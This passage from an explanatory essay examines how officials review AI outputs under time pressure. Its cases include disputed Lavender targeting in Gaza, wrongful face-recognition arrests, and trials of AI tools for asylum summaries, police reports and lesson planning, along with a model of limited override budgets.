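The most detailed public account of AI in recent target selection is *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army largely treated its output as if a person had made the decision. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

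At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Confirming that a target was male could catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not male civil-defence workers or men with the same name as a fighter.

The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to compare the officers' accounts with the military's records, so the 20-second figure may describe one officer's practice in one period. A log of how long each review took and which sources the reviewer opened could settle much of the dispute.

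### Automation bias or bad procedure

These failures call for different remedies:

| Case | Main failure | Automation bias in the strict sense? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US face matches | Police sought no independent evidence | Often, among detectives who knew about the match |
| Maccabi match report | An unchecked AI claim passed as police research | Probably at the first step, helped by confirmation bias |
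| Dutch childcare benefits | Staff did not question the model's selection | Partly, but the harsh rule did most of the damage |
| US court rulings | Chambers issued drafts as if somebody had checked them | Perhaps for the intern and the clerk |
| Tornado shootdown | The crew had little time and no good means of checking | Doubtful |
| Gaza target selection (disputed) | Reviewers had too little time | Unclear, since the pace may have been policy |

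If the complaint is accurate, Dillon's arrest is the clearest example of automation bias, because the officer followed the match despite having evidence against it. Bussa also had a number plate that pointed away from Williams. But leaving such facts out of a warrant request is a separate failure, and it misled people who never used the software. The police in the second and third Maryland counties can't have deferred to a machine if they didn't know one was involved.

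The Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 had been trained to trust the system, and the information in front of them gave them little reason to doubt it. Their commanders had put them in a position where a careful person would probably have made the same mistake. Blaming the crew would be an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

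Training officials to resist automation bias would therefore help in only some of these cases. Preventing most of the errors would have required a change in procedure or equipment, such as banning warrants without independent evidence, labelling every claim that came from AI, or providing a radio. Such changes are also easier to enforce than an instruction to be vigilant.

### The errors that officials caught

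Cases like these can show how review fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails. When a detective sees that the man in a face match was in prison on the day of the crime and discards the match, nobody sues and no newspaper reports it. London officers dismissed many face-recognition alerts, and researchers know this only because they were there to watch.

Detroit police made 100 face-recognition searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One of them led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The former police chief once guessed that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police relied on it alone. If his guess was close, Detroit's detectives must have discarded dozens of false leads that year, unless many searches returned no candidate.

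The known cases also leave out errors that never came to light. The police who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest didn't tell the court about the face match, and her case became public almost five years after her arrest. Someone with a weaker alibi might have pleaded guilty without learning that software had identified them.

The same problem applies to weapons. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, so the system had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Two fatal shootdowns could be consistent with a very low error rate, which matters when deciding whether to keep the system.

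Occasionally a caught error becomes public. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had found files on several Palestinians in which the only incriminating evidence was a list titled "finals" in Arabic. It was a list of students taking an exam. He caught the error by opening the document and reading it, and he worried that younger officers under pressure to find targets would not do the same.

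## Workload, and where AI saves officials time

An officer can catch an error by opening a document only if there is time to open it. Officials with too many cases often have none to spare, which is also why they want software to do some of their reading and writing. A heavy workload therefore makes AI's help more valuable and its mistakes harder to catch. Whether a tool saves any time overall depends on a simple sum:

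net saving = time saved on the first version − time spent checking it − (share that need correcting × time per correction)

Suppose software drafts an appointment letter and saves a caseworker 10 minutes of writing. Checking takes 2 minutes, and one letter in ten needs a 5-minute correction, so the net saving averages 7.5 minutes. Now suppose it writes up a long interview and saves 40 minutes of writing. Comparing the text with the recording takes 30 minutes, and half the write-ups need 25 minutes of corrections, so the caseworker loses an average of 2.5 minutes. A colleague who skips the checking will appear to save the full 40 minutes.

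### Asylum interviews and country policy

The UK's interior ministry has tried two tools with the staff who decide asylum claims. One uses a language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in different countries and summarises the relevant parts.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots held between May and December 2024. Staff with AI summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Staff with an AI search tool spent 37 minutes less per case looking for country information. These are large savings, but staff logged their own times, and the department didn't assign staff to the groups at random.

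The 23-minute figure also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't report how long the checks took. If a specialist needed 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the department saved no staff time. If the department drops these checks and the error rate stays the same, about nine in every hundred summaries that decision-makers receive will be faulty.

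Assessors later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed the specialists' check, but it doesn't show what decision-makers would have done with the 9% that failed it.

Decision-makers could not easily have caught those errors, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some staff said this was why they saved little time. The search tool did give references, and staff also had to open the full policy document. A legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN objects that both tools write new text for the decision-maker instead of only indexing the sources. Both tools do write new text, but this matters less when the source is open on the same screen.

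In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Norris (2025), said that all asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool by November 2025. The department planned to introduce the summaries fully in the new year.

### Police reports and witness statements

In the best trial of a drafting tool, *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write their reports as usual. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to write the narrative, which the officer must correct and approve. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who said the tool saved 82% of report-writing time.

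The police computer system recorded when officers opened and submitted 755 reports, and these times showed no significant saving. The planned analysis estimated a saving of about 30 minutes per report, but a few reports took so long that the margin of error was nearly 80 minutes either way, so the trial could have missed a real saving.

Excluding the longest 5%, reports took about 47 minutes in the control group and 3 minutes longer with AI. The plausible range ran from 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. Another analysis, which kept the longest reports but gave them less weight, is consistent with a saving of up to about 20%. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but perhaps not a modest one.

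Adams and colleagues suggest that writing the narrative was not most of the work. Officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common offences. The trial used a 2024 model. A current one would surely write better, but it would save little more time unless it also did the data entry.

In a trial of Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports, the officers who used it were not measurably faster as a group. But about half of them said it saved them time, the trial's lead researcher recalls in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). Some may have been right about their own reports. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the same product after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing its reports cut into the savings, according to the digital-rights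 group EFF.

An AI assistant seems to have added to the workload of police in Hertfordshire, England, who interview some victims of domestic abuse by video. Its first version could draft a witness statement within two or three minutes of the call, but *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) reports that each incident took an average of 18.5 minutes more work when officers used it. At two to four incidents a shift, that comes to roughly an hour. The figures come from the force's own performance data, not a randomised trial, so the incidents where officers used the tool may have been more difficult than the others.

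Checking the AI's statements is slow because a reader can't tell whether a plausible detail is right without going back to the recording or the victim. In one statement, the AI wrote that a man had taken the phone from the victim's hand and disconnected her emergency call. In the officer's version of the same interview, the man had knocked it out of her hand. The AI's early drafts also invented details about people's appearance and the weather.

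Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimate that a careful officer might rewrite half of the AI's text in that example. They also heard that other officers were checking statements again later, a step missing from the official description of the process. The 18.5 minutes doesn't include that second check, or the extra work of disclosing earlier versions of a statement when a case goes to court.

Later reviewers may notice a weakness without acting on it. In an experiment by Adams and others, 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but approved about 22% of each kind. Less complete reports are to be expected from a tool that works only from a transcript.

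Note-taking software for social workers has the same limitation. It can transcribe what a mother says during a home visit, but it can't record the empty fridge behind her unless somebody mentions it. The social worker has to add that afterwards and remember the conversation well enough to notice the software's mistakes.

### Lesson planning

Teachers have had better results. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), by Roy, Poet and colleagues, describes a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools, which were randomly assigned either to use ChatGPT or to a group asked not to use generative AI. Teachers in the ChatGPT schools spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons studied, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other schools. A summary of the same name by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, adds that an expert panel found no difference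 in the quality of the materials when it didn't know which group had produced them.

A second trial, in autumn 2025, tested Aila, a free planning tool built around England's national curriculum. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, primary teachers asked to use Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for the other teachers. The Aila group saved 49 minutes a week even though the comparison group could use other AI tools. The quality of the Aila group's materials was no worse.

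The 24% saving is also rather hard to explain. Teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. Even if Aila had cut the preparation time for those lessons to nothing, they would normally have had to take more than three times as long to prepare as an average lesson to account for the saving. That is possible because Aila is meant for planning lessons from scratch. But teachers recorded their time in diaries and knew which group they were in. The charity gives the result a high security rating, though the true saving may well be smaller.

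| Tool | Who or what recorded the time | Random assignment? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asylum summaries | Staff | No | 23 minutes saved per case, before specialists' checking |
| Asylum policy search | Staff | No | 37 minutes saved per case |
| Draft One, New Hampshire | Computer system | Yes | No significant change |
| Witness statements, Hertfordshire | Police performance data | No | 18.5 minutes added per incident |
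| ChatGPT for science lessons | Teachers | Yes | 25 minutes saved per week |
| Aila for primary lessons | Teachers | Yes | 49 minutes saved per week |

All the savings come from studies in which staff recorded their own time. The studies also covered different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the savings are imaginary. But after the New Hampshire result, an agency should use timestamps to check for savings before it cuts staff or raises targets.

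There is still good reason to expect AI to save teachers time. Teachers have to read a lesson plan anyway to teach from it, so much of the checking is already part of the job. They can also correct a poor worksheet during a lesson, and no pupil loses a legal right because of it.

Aila helped most when teachers were new to the profession or less confident in their subject. In Hertfordshire, officers who were dyslexic or found writing hard reported the largest savings, while experienced writers spent longer on corrections. But a teacher who doesn't know the subject well is also less likely to spot a mistake in a draft. None of these studies compared people with heavy and light caseloads, so we don't know whether overburdened officials gain most. It's plausible, and it fits the Colorado child-protection trial, where the score helped most in complex referrals.

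### Where the saved time goes

Saving time on one task may not shorten anyone's working day. In a survey reported in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026), half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had added work. *AI*, an article by NFER, the research organisation that ran the ChatGPT trial, reports that some teachers said they had spent the saved time on other teaching tasks, while others said they had less to do.

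In a benefits office, managers will probably decide how to use the time AI saves. Suppose a caseworker spends 70 minutes on each claim and decides six in a seven-hour day, and software then saves 20 minutes per claim. If the target stays at six, the caseworker gains two hours a day to phone doctors and compare summaries with files. If the target rises to eight, the caseworker has only 20 minutes a day for this work, or two and a half minutes per claim.

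Claimants would wait less under the higher target. But if 9% of the summaries are faulty, as in the asylum pilot, the caseworker will get three or four faulty ones a week and have almost no time to find them. A target of seven would leave ten minutes per claim. The agency could try each target for a month and plant errors in practice files to see how many its caseworkers catch.

Few agencies seem to record which option they have taken. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* advises British police forces to track how staff used the saved hours, by asking them to log their activities or interviewing some of them. An agency that promises "more time for complex cases" should be able to produce such a record.

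### Checking under pressure

Laboratory evidence supports the other half of the argument, that busy people check less well. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system in a simulated cockpit. They were good at noticing its failures when that was their only task, but missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The system was very different from modern AI, but the more recent studies of time pressure described earlier, on medical puzzles and pathology, support the same conclusion.

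These experiments lasted hours at most. Over years of casework, staff might develop good shortcuts, such as checking only the dates and amounts that usually go wrong, but they might also stop checking. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird think the biggest risk of the Hertfordshire tool is that officers under time pressure will miss subtle errors, but they didn't measure how many got through.

Pressure may also affect what officials remember. Adams argues in the podcast that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers who only review a report are likely to recall less of the incident when they testify a year later. He would have them start with their own notes or a spoken account, let the model turn it into a draft, and then edit every sentence. This is sensible, but it takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so busy officers will be tempted to just review a draft written by the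 model.

### Overrides as a limited budget

Officials who find an error may not be free to act on it. An override can require a supervisor's approval, a written justification or one of the few places in a better programme. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has a limited number of overrides and must decide when to use them.

The example is a housing service. Each period, a default rule gives a scarce place to the neediest household. Sometimes another household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the rule. The gain from overriding is the difference between the two households' benefits, or zero if the rule has already chosen the one that would benefit more.

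Suppose that a caseworker has one override to use over two days. On each day there is a 50% chance that overriding would do no good, a 25% chance that it would add 8 weeks of stable housing, and a 25% chance that it would add 40. On the second day, the caseworker should use the override for any gain, because there is nothing left to save it for. An unused override is therefore worth

0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 40 = 12 weeks

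on average at the end of the first day. If the first day offers a gain of 8, the caseworker should wait, and if it offers 40, the caseworker should act. This policy gains an average of 19 weeks over the two days, compared with 18 for a caseworker who takes the first gain available.

If the possible gains are 20 and 28 weeks instead of 8 and 40, the average is the same, so saving the override is still worth 12 weeks. But both gains now exceed 12, so the caseworker should take either one on the first day. The decision depends on the spread of the gains, not their size. Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply the value of waiting by ten, so the decisions would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. The official should wait when a few cases matter far more than the rest and act early when most gains are similar.

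The same reasoning applies with more days and more overrides. The official should use an override only when the gain exceeds what they can expect to gain by saving it for later. Once they have at least as many overrides left as days, saving one has no benefit, so they should override whenever there is any gain.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with the St. Louis homelessness records described earlier, which cover 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used no AI and had no official quota of overrides. An override here is a departure from simple rules that reproduce their usual choices between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support.

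The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 22% lower at weekends. Pokharel and colleagues think staff dealt with a backlog on Mondays, and overrides were harder at weekends because the central intake hotline was closed. The kinds of households arriving may also have differed by day.

Overrides were more closely related to vacancies than to workload. For each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing fell by about 5%. This fits the idea that caseworkers ration scarce places, but it is weak evidence for the model itself, because nobody could observe how much each household stood to gain. It also gives little support to the idea that caseload alone determines how often officials depart from a rule.

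Rationing makes sense for housing, since a place given to one household is not available to another, but it makes much less sense for a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. If a caseworker finds that the software has wrongly refused a disability claim, the claimant should get the money even if the caseworker has already overridden five refusals that week. An agency that makes overrides slow or awkward unintentionally limits their number, and caseworkers may save them for people in more obvious distress.

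### Tasks that suit stretched staff

Retrieval is the most promising use for a busy office, provided the software links to the original and the official reads it. The asylum search tool worked this way, as did the assistant that helped people check default judgments faster and with fewer errors. Transcription is also useful if the agency keeps the recording, because an official can replay a doubtful sentence. It is best to keep the transcript separate from any narrative the software writes from it, so that a reader can tell what the person actually said.

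Sorting can save a lot of work when cases resemble each other. Some German courts use software on mass claims about diesel cars and delayed flights to pick out the details that differ between claims, so that judges can deal with similar ones together. A judge who opens a misfiled claim can see the mistake, so the risk is greater when sorting determines whether anyone opens the file.

Short AI drafts suit overworked officials when the facts come from a few known fields, such as a name, a date and an amount. Long narratives based on interviews suit them least, because an official can check them thoroughly only by listening to the interview again. Summaries without references are hard to check for the same reason. An agency that still wants AI to write either kind should include checking time in each official's workload, and should not count any time as saved until somebody has measured it.

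For the disability claim, the caseworker should therefore ask the software for every passage about sitting, standing and lifting, with page numbers, before asking for a two-page summary. The search could miss something, but it would have a good chance of finding both the surgeon's letter on page 12 and the physiotherapist's note on page 61, which would take only a few minutes to read.
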